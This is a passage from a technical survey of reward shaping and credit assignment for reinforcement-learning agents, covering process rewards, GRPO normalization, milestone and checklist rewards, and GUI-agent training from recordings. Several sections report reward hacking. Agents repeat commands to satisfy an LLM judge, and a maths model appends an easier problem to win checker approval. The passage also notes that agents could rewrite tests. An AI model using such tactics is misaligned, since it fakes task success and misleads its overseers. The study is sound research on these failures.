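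Another remedy is to give the bonus only when the attempt succeeds. In *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a model searches for evidence before it judges which of two long answers is better. A correct judgement earns a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 if the model chose suitable search tools. When the team rewarded tool use regardless of the judgement, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. When they rewarded only correct judgements, with no bonus for tool use, it avoided the tools and performed worse. The success condition therefore prevents excessive searching, but how much accuracy it adds is unknown because the team reports no accuracy for the version without it.

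The condition also limits how much the bonus can distort the agent's choice of policy. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ earns between $p$ and $1.5p$, so the agent can't gain by switching to one that succeeds less than two thirds as often. Without the condition, a policy that never succeeds could still earn 0.5. But the condition also removes the bonus when every attempt fails, which is when an agent with a sparse reward most needs another signal.

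In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train software agents on the result of the task, on judgements of whether each stage met its goal, and on a penalty for individual tool calls. A language model makes some of the stage judgements, and an agent can satisfy it with empty routines, such as rerunning the same test several times to appear to be fixing and retrying. Automatic checks therefore penalize repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. These checks never give a positive reward, so an agent can't gain by triggering them repeatedly.

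After 30 training steps, an agent using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model resolved 56.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained with the penalty and 49.4% when trained without it. The agent trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, but such repetition almost disappeared when the penalty was used. However, the checks catch only the patterns that someone has thought to list.

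### A useful score pursued too long

A process reward may encourage the right behaviour early in training and too much of it later. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high scores usually reflect real quality at first, but strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

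In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) observed this in an agent that edits film trailers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 50 updates on four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and a "Fine Cut" that adds sound and transitions. Fine Cut attempts were the longest, taking the untrained model about 87 turns. One Gemini model scored each turn for the process reward. Fixed checks and a different Gemini model scored the finished work.

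With the process reward at a constant weight of 0.5, the process and outcome rewards both rose at first. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more frames, wrote more reasoning and made more tool calls, and in 44.1% of attempts it exhausted its budget. Inspecting frames is usually sensible, so a judge that scores one turn at a time may approve each inspection even as the agent uses up the budget it needs to finish. Zhao and colleagues then kept the weight at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to 0 by update 30, and used only the outcome reward after that.

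| Training | Fine Cut score | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, constant weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, faded out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

Fading out the process reward raised the Fine Cut score by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone. On the three shorter types of task, the two methods scored about the same, averaging 0.568 and 0.559. Keeping the process reward's weight constant lowered the score for choosing shots, one of the shorter types, from the untrained model's 0.657 to 0.482.

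Fine Cut may benefit more because its attempts mix good and bad turns. The process judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, while on the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones. A single score for the whole attempt is least informative when the turns differ this much. The benefit of fading the process reward is less certain than it appears in the table, because Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade it after seeing where the constant-weight run went wrong. A new task would need its own schedule, and finding one requires an outcome measure that the process reward doesn't influence.

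### Small bonuses that normalization makes large

Designers often give an added reward a small coefficient so that it can't compete with the task's own reward, but GRPO can cancel that coefficient. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with agents that earn a bonus for predicting what they will see next. The title refers to an old puzzle about why minds that try to avoid surprise don't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

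At each step, Wang's agents predicted a few facts about the next observation, such as their location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction as $\Phi_t$, between 0 and 1, and the agent earned

$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

These rewards look harmless because they add up to at most 0.1 per attempt, while success in ALFWorld earns 10. The shaping theorem doesn't cover them, even though they resemble potential-based shaping, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions.

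Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, and their changes in prediction score add up to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With coefficient $\lambda$, their rewards are $0.2\lambda$, $0.4\lambda$, $0.6\lambda$ and $0.8\lambda$. The mean is $0.5\lambda$ and the standard deviation is $0.224\lambda$. Dividing one by the other removes $\lambda$:

| Coefficient | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
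|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.03, −0.01, +0.01, +0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.003, −0.001, +0.001, +0.003 |

When every attempt in a group fails, the one with the best predictions gets an advantage as large as a success would normally get. If one of the attempts had succeeded and earned 10, the standard deviation would be about 4.3 and, at $\lambda = 0.1$, the bonus would shift the advantages by only about 0.01. The coefficient $\lambda$ therefore keeps the bonus small in mixed groups but cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, which are the most common kind early in training on a hard task. Wang's agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions, so in those runs $\lambda$ cancels exactly only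 when the prediction reward dominates the differences within a group.

The effect was larger in practice than in this example. Wang's training code pooled the individual steps from four attempts of up to 50 steps each, and one extreme value among 200 can get an advantage of about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction. Pooling also meant that the small total no longer offered protection, because the code standardized each step's reward separately instead of adding them up first.

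The study covers 74 training setups, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing a task. The collapse reinforces itself because the magnified prediction reward draws the agent to familiar, predictable states. The agent then succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures in which only the prediction reward varies. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34.4% and then fell to 0 by training step 85. Prediction-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, and all three runs collapsed.

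The table compares ALFWorld results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run per setup. The middle column is the average of the last six checks during training, and the last column is the final model's result on a test of 140 games.

| Setup | Late in training, % | Final test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction signal | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Prediction reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6 | 52.9 |
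| No prediction signal and no division | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups left out | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Imitating correct predictions | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Imitating correct predictions in shuffled order | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Imitating random vocabulary in the same format | 73.4 | 87.1 |
| Imitating random words without the format | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Extra training passes, nothing to imitate | 48.9 | 48.6 |

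Removing the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division was necessary for it. But the resulting agent did no better than one trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward, so the reward had no measurable benefit. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

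The division alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't get stuck at zero. An agent can make its surroundings more predictable by staying put, but nothing it does will raise a random score. GiGPO, which kept the division within groups, also collapsed, but PPO, which has no such division, didn't.

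Fading out the reward worked only if the reward was gone before performance started to decline. An early fade ended at 40.1%, while a slower one collapsed like the rest. Nothing Wang tried, including switching off the division, revived an agent after the collapse. However, a rule that checked for near-perfect predictions, attempts of nearly full length and falling randomness in the agent's choices flagged three further collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance.

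The last five rows of the table test a different way of using the predictions. The agent earned no reward for them and instead practised writing the correct ones, as in ordinary supervised training. Success rose well above the baseline, but it rose at least as much with shuffled predictions and random vocabulary, placebos that keep the extra training and remove the information. The gain therefore came from the extra updates themselves, not from learning to predict the world, perhaps because the updates acted as a regularizer. The method was also unreliable with the 8-billion-parameter model, where practising the correct predictions left two of three runs stuck at zero while the third reached 85.0%.

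The cancellation is algebraic, so it can occur with other process rewards. Lean4AgenticRL gives its stage judgements a weight of 0.2 in failed attempts, then divides by the standard deviation among steps at the same stage. If every attempt in a group fails, the 0.2 cancels too. Its agents still improved, and earlier results with ProCredit also suggest that agents can learn something useful from differences among failed attempts. The danger depends on how easily the agent can raise the added reward without doing the task.

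DM-PRM standardizes its process scores separately and then multiplies them by their weight, so the weight keeps its effect. It also never divides by less than 0.1, which stops tiny differences from becoming large. In the example with $\lambda = 0.1$, this floor would reduce the largest advantage from 1.34 to 0.30. However, when Wang standardized the prediction reward separately and capped the result, the agent avoided collapse but reached only 31.2%, so separate standardization doesn't fully make up for a poor signal.

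### Good steps that hide a fatal one

Adding up step scores lets good steps make up for bad ones, which they usually can't do in a proof or a calculation. Suppose a judge gives ten steps of a solution 0.9 each and one fatal error 0.1, for a total of 9.1. A correct solution of five steps at 0.9 each totals 4.5. The wrong solution scores higher, and adding more easy steps would increase its lead.

*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Its method, PURE, trains the model to maximize

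$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the process reward for step $t$. The idea comes from the way people use step scorers to choose among finished solutions, where the worst step decides how good a solution is. In the example, the flawed solution now scores 0.1 and the correct one 0.9. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so this objective also removes the incentive to pad a solution.

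The minimum suits tasks in which one error ruins everything that follows, but agents can often recover from a mistake. In the WebShop attempt, the agent opened the wrong item, went back and bought the right one. The minimum would score that whole attempt by the wrong click. It is also sensitive to errors by the judge, especially on long tasks. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of marking each good step as bad, a flawless five-step solution has a 23% chance of a bad minimum, and a flawless 50-step attempt has a 92% chance.

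Rahman and colleagues tested a less drastic way to keep good steps from offsetting bad ones. In an accepted solution, only the steps that the checker marked correct received positive credit. In a rejected one, only the steps it marked incorrect received negative credit. Average accuracy on three sets of competition-style problems was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every step received the credit for the final verdict. But without a penalty for the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The checker performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so selecting steps this way had little effect.

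### Outcome rewards can fail too

Rewarding only the final result keeps the agent from collecting rewards for individual steps, but it can still exploit the way that result is judged. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a checker that evaluates only the answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification. An agent that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests it has to pass.

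Rahman and colleagues saw an extreme case when they rewarded only the checker's final verdict on each maths solution. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different problem it could already solve. The checker judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps for two of the three checkers, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. In another test, the team rewarded agreement with the most common answer among 16 attempts. After about 150 steps, the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

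Rahman and colleagues remedied the appended problems by requiring exactly one answer, in a fixed format, with nothing after it. Under those rules, the model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when its reward came from the verdict of a checker that explained its judgement of each step, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on the known correct answers.

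## Trajectory-aware reward shaping from recorded demonstrations

An agent that operates a phone or computer usually needs a live device to find out whether its attempt succeeded. Live attempts are slow, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Recorded demonstrations avoid both problems because they hold the screen and the expert's action at every step, so a program can check the agent's choice without running the device. But training on one recorded step at a time ignores how mistakes accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical tasks on graphical interfaces at 50 to 200 steps. It notes that the total error from imperfect imitation can grow with the square of the task's length, because a wrong click leads to screens that the demonstrations never covered.

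*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases each step's reward on the quality of the whole attempt, even though the attempt takes place entirely on a recorded demonstration.

### Building attempts from a recording

SOLAR-RL turns one recording into eight attempts:

1. At every recorded screen, the agent proposes eight candidate actions.
2. The method chains candidates that share a number, so the third candidates from all the screens form the third attempt.
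3. A program compares each action with the expert's and gives it a raw score $q_t$ between 0 and 1. A click scores less the further it lands from the expert's click, typed text scores by its overlap with the expert's text, and a button such as Back scores 1 only if it is the right one.
4. Fixed thresholds decide whether each action is valid. The attempt ends at its first invalid step, and the method discards everything after it.

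The attempt then gets a trajectory score,

$$R^{\text{traj}} = \frac{\sum_t q_t}{T} + \frac{T}{N} + \mathbb{1}(\text{success}),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, including the invalid one, and $N$ is the length of the expert's path. The last term is 1 if the attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise.

To divide this score among the steps, the method first gives each step a signed score $u_t$, which is $q_t$ for a valid step and $-(1-q_t)$ for an invalid one. A valid step then gets the base reward $b_t = u_t / S_{\text{pos}}$, where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is the sum of all the positive scores. An invalid step gets

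$$b_t = -\left(\frac{|u_t|}{S_{\text{neg}}} + \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{err}}}{\bar T}\right),$$

where $S_{\text{neg}}$ is the total size of the negative scores, $n_{\text{err}}$ is their number, $\bar T$ is the average length of the attempts in the batch and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. Finally, the method takes the gap between the trajectory score and the sum of the base rewards, $\Delta = R^{\text{traj}} - \sum_t b_t$, and spreads it equally over the $n_{\text{pos}}$ valid steps:

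$$r_t = \begin{cases} b_t + \Delta / n_{\text{pos}} & \text{if the step is valid,} \\ b_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The step rewards now add up to the trajectory score. Since an attempt stops at its first invalid step, only that step has a negative reward, and the first term of its penalty is always 1. A click that just misses the target therefore receives the same penalty as one far from it.

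### A failed attempt and a flawless one

Suppose the expert's path has five steps, and an attempt gets raw scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, with the third step invalid. The trajectory score is $2.0/3 + 3/5 = 1.27$. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and an average length of 4, the rewards are as follows.

| Step | Raw score | Signed score | Base reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.56 | +1.20 |
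| 2 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.44 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Total | | | −0.03 | +1.27 |

A flawless five-step success has a trajectory score of 3, so each step receives 0.60. Under the published formulas, a valid step therefore receives about twice as much in the failed attempt as in the successful one. The next table shows this pattern for attempts whose valid steps are perfect and whose invalid step scores 0.

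| Valid steps before the breakdown | Trajectory score | Reward per valid step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.71 |
| 5 (success) | 3.00 | 0.60 |

When an attempt breaks down early, the trajectory score is divided among fewer valid steps. Rescaling also adds the invalid step's penalty back to the valid steps' rewards, because the total must equal the trajectory score. Raising the penalty weight would therefore increase the rewards for valid steps in failed attempts.

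Whether this affects what the agent learns depends on how the rewards are converted to advantages. The paper's appendix gives a discount of 0.95 and describes the setup as matching its GRPO baseline apart from the reward, but gives no formula for the conversion and no value for the penalty weight. According to the text, every step receives the trajectory score itself. These details fit at least three readings, and step 1 gets different credit under each.

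| What the trainer compares at step 1 | Failed attempt | Flawless success |
|---|---|---|
| The step reward alone | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| The step reward plus the trajectory score | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| The discounted sum of step rewards from step 1 on | 1.31 | 2.71 |

Only the first reading would favour step 1 of the failed attempt. Even under that reading, a valid step always earns a positive reward and an invalid step always earns less than −1, so training would still push the agent towards the expert's action at each screen. The distortion would affect only comparisons between valid steps.

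Those comparisons may carry little information anyway. Zhou and colleagues describe the eight candidates at each screen as independent, and the next screen comes from the recording whichever valid action the agent chose. If a candidate doesn't depend on earlier ones in its chain, a valid action at step 1 can't have caused the mistake at step 3. The difference between 1.20 and 0.60 would then reflect which later candidates happened to have the same number as the step 1 candidate.

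### Limits of a recording

The scheme isn't potential-based, because its total reward depends on how far a failed attempt gets. As with ProCredit, an agent can therefore earn more by always getting four of the five steps right than by succeeding occasionally and otherwise failing early. But an agent trained on a recording rarely has to choose between progress and success, because matching the expert at every step maximizes both.

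A more serious problem is that the expert's path is only one way to do a task. If the expert opened a settings page from the menu and the agent uses the search bar, the agent fails at that step even if its route would have worked. Zhou and colleagues reply that the method doesn't depend on where validity scores come from, so a learned verifier or reward model could replace the expert's labels. They add that such models would introduce noise, drifting calibration and reward hacking. Even if a verifier accepted the agent's use of the search bar, the recording still wouldn't contain the screen that follows.

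For the same reason, the agent can't practise recovering from mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent manages to resend a text message only after it leaves the wrong screen and gives up on a long press that does nothing. Under SOLAR-RL's rule, an attempt like this would end at the first mistake unless the expert had made the same one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent never encounters pop-ups, delays or unusual workflows that are missing from the data, and that the method simulates live feedback but doesn't replace it. They tested it mainly on Android, and a desktop version would need new validity rules for actions such as dragging, hovering and switching windows.

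### Continuing past a mistake

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also trains on recordings but lets the agent continue after a mistake. The agent moves to the next recorded screen if its action matches the expert's. Otherwise, a "patch" replaces the agent's action in the history with the expert's, and the attempt resumes from there. The patch can include reasoning written by another model or by the agent itself, but the final version of the method inserts only the action and allows one patch per attempt.

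The agent's own reasoning and actions stay in its history, so an early step can affect later ones even though the screens are fixed. In one task, the agent has to read a transaction from a picture of a receipt and enter it in another app. If it notes the amount when it sees the receipt, it can type the amount correctly several screens later. Chains of independent candidates can't reflect that benefit.

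Each step earns 0.1 for correct formatting, another 0.4 for the right type of action and another 0.5 for exactly matching the expert's action. A step's return also includes later rewards, discounted by 0.5, up to the next mismatch. That discount worked best in the team's tests. If the agent matches the expert at every step of a five-step task except the third, where it clicks in the wrong place, the returns of the first two steps don't include rewards from the fourth and fifth.

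| Return from step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with a patch at step 3 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Flawless attempt | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The two correct steps before the mistake have lower returns than in the flawless attempt, while the two after it have the same returns. SOLAR-RL would have discarded steps 4 and 5. UI-S1 standardizes these returns across attempts at the same step and adds a standardized score for the whole attempt. Lu and colleagues describe that score as the total return, but their formula uses the return at the last step, which is 1.00 for both attempts, so both get the same score.

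UI-S1 also treats valid routes that differ from the expert's as mistakes, and its patch puts the agent back on the expert's path. The method does not show what a wrong click would have done. On AndroidWorld's live phone tasks, UI-S1 and SOLAR-RL had almost the same success rate, at 34.0% and 33.7%.

### Milestones in a live environment

With a simulator, a method can reward progress without an expert demonstration. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present BEACON, which divides each attempt into segments at milestones, such as picking up the right object or heating it. BEACON needs rules to detect these milestones. The rules search for certain phrases in the environment's replies in ALFWorld, track page changes in WebShop, and use subgoal signals provided by the environment in ScienceWorld, which simulates experiments.

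If an attempt reaches milestone $k$ at step $t_k$, each step $t$ in the segment leading up to it earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.95,$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is a fixed reward. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON subtracts the average reward per step among attempts that reached at least $k$ milestones and adds the result to the GRPO score. A mistake late in the task therefore doesn't reduce the segment credit of earlier steps. The justification is that once the agent has reached a milestone, how it got there hardly matters for what follows. Wang and colleagues note that this is only approximately true when the agent has limited time or carries resources forward.

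Within a segment, credit depends only on the distance to the milestone. Suppose one attempt picks up a mug in two steps and another in six, with $R_{\text{ms}} = 1$. The average is 0.93, so the last two steps of each attempt get +0.02 and +0.07, while the first four steps of the slower attempt get between −0.16 and −0.03. If one of those four steps was opening the cupboard that held the mug, it still gets negative segment credit.

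BEACON can learn from attempts that GRPO treats as complete failures. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, between 39% and 47% of GRPO's training attempts reached a milestone but failed the task. BEACON raised the share of attempts that gave a useful training signal from 23.7% to 82.0%. Its success rate on ScienceWorld was 45.3%, compared with 21.1% for GRPO and 25.8% for GiGPO. On long ALFWorld tasks, BEACON reached 92.9% and GRPO 53.5%. However, the results for long tasks are identical to those for one type of task, placing two objects, so they are narrow evidence about the effect of task length. All training used one random seed.

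The ablations show that the choice of milestones matters. The success rate on ALFWorld was 91.4% with real milestones, 82.8% when half of them were ignored, and 74.2% when attempts were split at random points, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. Without the score for the whole attempt, success fell to 23.4%, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later.

Another ablation gives an idea of how noisy the results are. With $\gamma = 1$, every step in a completed segment earns the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves 0 and BEACON becomes GRPO. That version scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, close to GRPO's 72.8%, but 64.1% on WebShop, where the paper lists GRPO at 56.8%. Two methods that are identical by the published formulas therefore differ by about 7 points on WebShop. Both GRPO figures match those that Feng and colleagues published with GiGPO, so a difference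 in setup may explain the gap. This makes BEACON's 10.6-point lead over GiGPO on WebShop less certain.

### A checklist for every transition

A milestone rewards finishing part of a task, but an agent may learn something useful long before that. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of an untrained agent's attempts failed and 85.6% of its groups of attempts contained no success. But 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts showed some useful signal, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

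Before training, TRCA has a language model write a checklist for each type of task. Evidence items describe information to find, execution items describe operations to complete, and invalidity items describe malformed or impossible actions. During training, TRCA checks every transition against the list without calling a judge model. One reward counts all the items that a transition satisfies, with invalidity items counting against it. The other rewards only evidence and execution items that the attempt hasn't satisfied before. The combined reward is

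$$r_t = 0.2\, r_t^{\text{all}} + 0.8\, r_t^{\text{new}}.$$

If an item is worth 0.25, the agent earns that amount the first time it satisfies the item and 0.05 each time after that, so looking at the same object five more times earns as much reward as finding something new. As in ProCredit, the agent keeps its reward for partial progress when an attempt fails.

TRCA adds these rewards to the result of the task, then compares the returns of steps taken in similar states, as GiGPO does. Because it also divides by the standard deviation, the overall size of the checklist rewards cancels in a group without a success, as the size of the prediction bonus did in Wang's experiments. The agents didn't collapse here, perhaps because most of the reward is given only once per item.

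The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5 models. TRCA's figures average three training runs.

| Method and origin of the figures | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as reported with BEACON | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, as reported with BEACON | 86.1 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| GRPO, as reported with TRCA | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
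| GiGPO, as reported with TRCA | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO, as reported with TRCA | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

TRCA's lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs. On WebShop it is about 3 points, roughly twice that variation. TRCA's 13.4-point lead over GiGPO with the smaller model is harder to believe, because plain GRPO beats GiGPO by 6.4 points in the same comparison. On seven sets of search questions, TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one, ahead of HCAPO's 43.5% and 47.3%.

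Both rewards contributed, but removing the one for new items hurt performance more. Using only that reward still lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3% with the smaller model, so penalties for invalid actions and repeated credit together helped somewhat.

### Subgoals identified afterwards

A list of subgoals written in advance can still miss a good solution that nobody expected, so Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, look for subgoals only after the attempt is over. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model reads the instruction and what the agent wrote at each step, then divides the attempt into groups of consecutive actions with a common purpose. Using screenshots and later actions in the group, it judges whether each action worked and whether it advanced that purpose. It judges in the same way whether each group advanced the task, and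 revises these judgments once it has seen all the groups.

A fixed table turns each pair of verdicts into a score between 0 and 1, and the reward for an action is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}} \times r^{\text{group}}.$$

If an agent correctly formats the wrong spreadsheet column, the action may score 1.0 for its subgoal, but the group of actions it belongs to scores 0 because it harms the task, so the action receives no reward. The method standardizes these rewards over all steps of all attempts at the task, then adds them to the GRPO score at half weight.

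The five methods differ in what they have to know and in how they treat a route that nobody planned for.

| Method | Live environment in training | What it has to know | Another valid route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-RL | No | The expert's action at every step | Ends the attempt as a failure |
| UI-S1 | No | The expert's action at every step | Counts as a mistake, and the expert's action replaces it |
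| BEACON | Yes | Rules that detect milestones | Earns credit for the milestones it reaches |
| TRCA | Yes | A checklist for each type of task | Earns credit for listed items, in any order |
| Adaptive groups | Yes | The instruction and the record of the attempt | Earns credit if the judge finds it useful |

The adaptive method needs no list, but depends heavily on its judge. On CUARewardBench, where people labelled key actions as good or bad, the method classified 81.3% of them correctly. The same model reached 67.3% and 70.8% with the benchmark's two standard prompts, and GPT-5 reached at most 77.7%. Treating the whole attempt as one group lowered the method's accuracy to 75.7%, and using fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. Finding every error in an attempt was much harder. On CUAStepBench, which labels every step, the method caught 57.2% of the errors, but only 30.6%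 of the steps it flagged were wrong. With the same model, the competing method SeekJudge caught 30.8% of the errors, and 44.0% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

Shang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent, UI-TARS-1.5, on OSWorld tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet. Averaged over three runs, the untrained agent completed 22.6% of the tasks. GRPO raised this to 30.4%, GRPO with SeekJudge's scores to 31.4%, and GRPO with adaptive groups to 34.5%. The gain from adaptive groups over plain GRPO was largest in the browser, at 6.4 points, and smallest in the presentation program, at 1.7. SeekJudge's scores entered training in the same way, so the 3.1-point difference between the two methods comes from the scores themselves, despite the many false alarms.

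## Whether whole-trajectory training keeps single-step skills

Training on whole attempts could damage skills an agent already has, because the score for a failed attempt also penalizes its sensible clicks. Zhou and colleagues report that SOLAR-RL avoids this damage by bringing "global trajectory context into atomic action learning". That phrase conflates three questions: whether the reward depends on the whole attempt, whether the agent trains on complete tasks or isolated steps, and whether it sees its earlier steps when it acts.

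A method can do any one of these without the others. For example, *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to make better use of its history, but trained it on isolated steps and rewarded it only for matching the recorded action.

| Method | Reward depends on later steps | Trains on complete tasks | What the agent sees of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step GRPO, UI-S1's baseline | No | No | The expert's actions |
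| SOLAR-RL | Yes | Only by chaining separate candidates | No earlier screenshots |
| UI-S1 | Yes | Yes, on recorded screens | Its own output and recent screenshots |
| HiconAgent | No | No | Up to two earlier screens and actions |

### From step accuracy to task success

Single-step accuracy is how often an agent picks the right next action when tested on one step in isolation. Suppose it is $p$ at every step, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

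$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 693 |

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes about 61% of 50-step tasks, but at 98% accuracy it completes only about 36%. A decline too small to notice on a single-step test could therefore greatly reduce success on long tasks.

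Real tasks break these assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changes mattered, a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. If only 5 of 50 steps can ruin a task, 99% accuracy per step gives 95% success. Mistakes may also cluster in certain tasks. An agent that is perfect on half its tasks and 98% accurate per step on the rest still averages 99%, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks. The number of steps can also vary, since repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80.

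Across agents, single-step accuracy is only loosely related to success on whole tasks. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy on Android Control, a set of recorded phone tasks, explained 47% of the variation in success on AndroidWorld's live tasks, and accuracy on GUI Odyssey, another recorded set, explained 40%. AgentCPM-GUI and UI-S1 have almost the same single-step accuracy on Android Control's harder instructions (69.2% and 68.2%), but they complete 16.4% and 34.0% of the live tasks, respectively.

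Lu and colleagues propose a better predictor, which explained 93% of the variation. The agent works through a recorded task with its own output in its history, and the test stops at the first mismatch with the expert. The score is the average of the share of steps completed and the share of tasks completed. This changes two things at once, since the test uses the agent's own history and also counts unbroken runs of correct steps. The evidence is also thin, since the paper lists both Android Control and AndroidWorld scores for only nine models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of which the team trained.

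### SOLAR-RL's results

SOLAR-RL trains in two stages, first on single actions and then on attempts reconstructed from recordings. The table compares the finished agent's results, averaged over four runs, with those of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model it started from.

| Test | Untrained, % | SOLAR-RL, % |
|---|---|---|
| Android Control, simple steps: right type of action | 94.61 | 93.24 |
| Android Control, simple steps: fully correct | 85.05 | 88.57 |
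| Android Control, harder instructions: right type of action | 73.46 | 79.19 |
| Android Control, harder instructions: fully correct | 61.40 | 69.27 |
| GUI-Odyssey: right type of action | 61.89 | 87.60 |
| GUI-Odyssey: fully correct | 47.92 | 68.20 |

On simple steps, the agent became slightly worse at choosing the type of action, such as clicking or typing, and chose the wrong one about a quarter more often than before. But when it chose the right type, it got the rest of the action, such as where to click or what to type, right 95.0% of the time, up from 89.9%.

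The table has no row for the agent after the first stage, so it can't show what the second stage preserved. Training on single actions may have produced all of the gain on simple steps, or training on attempts may have increased or reduced that gain. The training data also included recordings from Android Control and GUI-Odyssey, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with these kinds of task.

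The evidence about the second stage comes from training curves that compare SOLAR-RL with GRPO trained on a sparse reward for the whole attempt. GRPO's average action reward rose at first, then collapsed after about 600 of the 650 training steps. SOLAR-RL's kept rising until it levelled off at about 0.75. Among single actions, the difference was clearest for PressBack, which an agent needs to leave a wrong screen. GRPO's reward for it fluctuated widely, while SOLAR-RL's soon passed 0.8.

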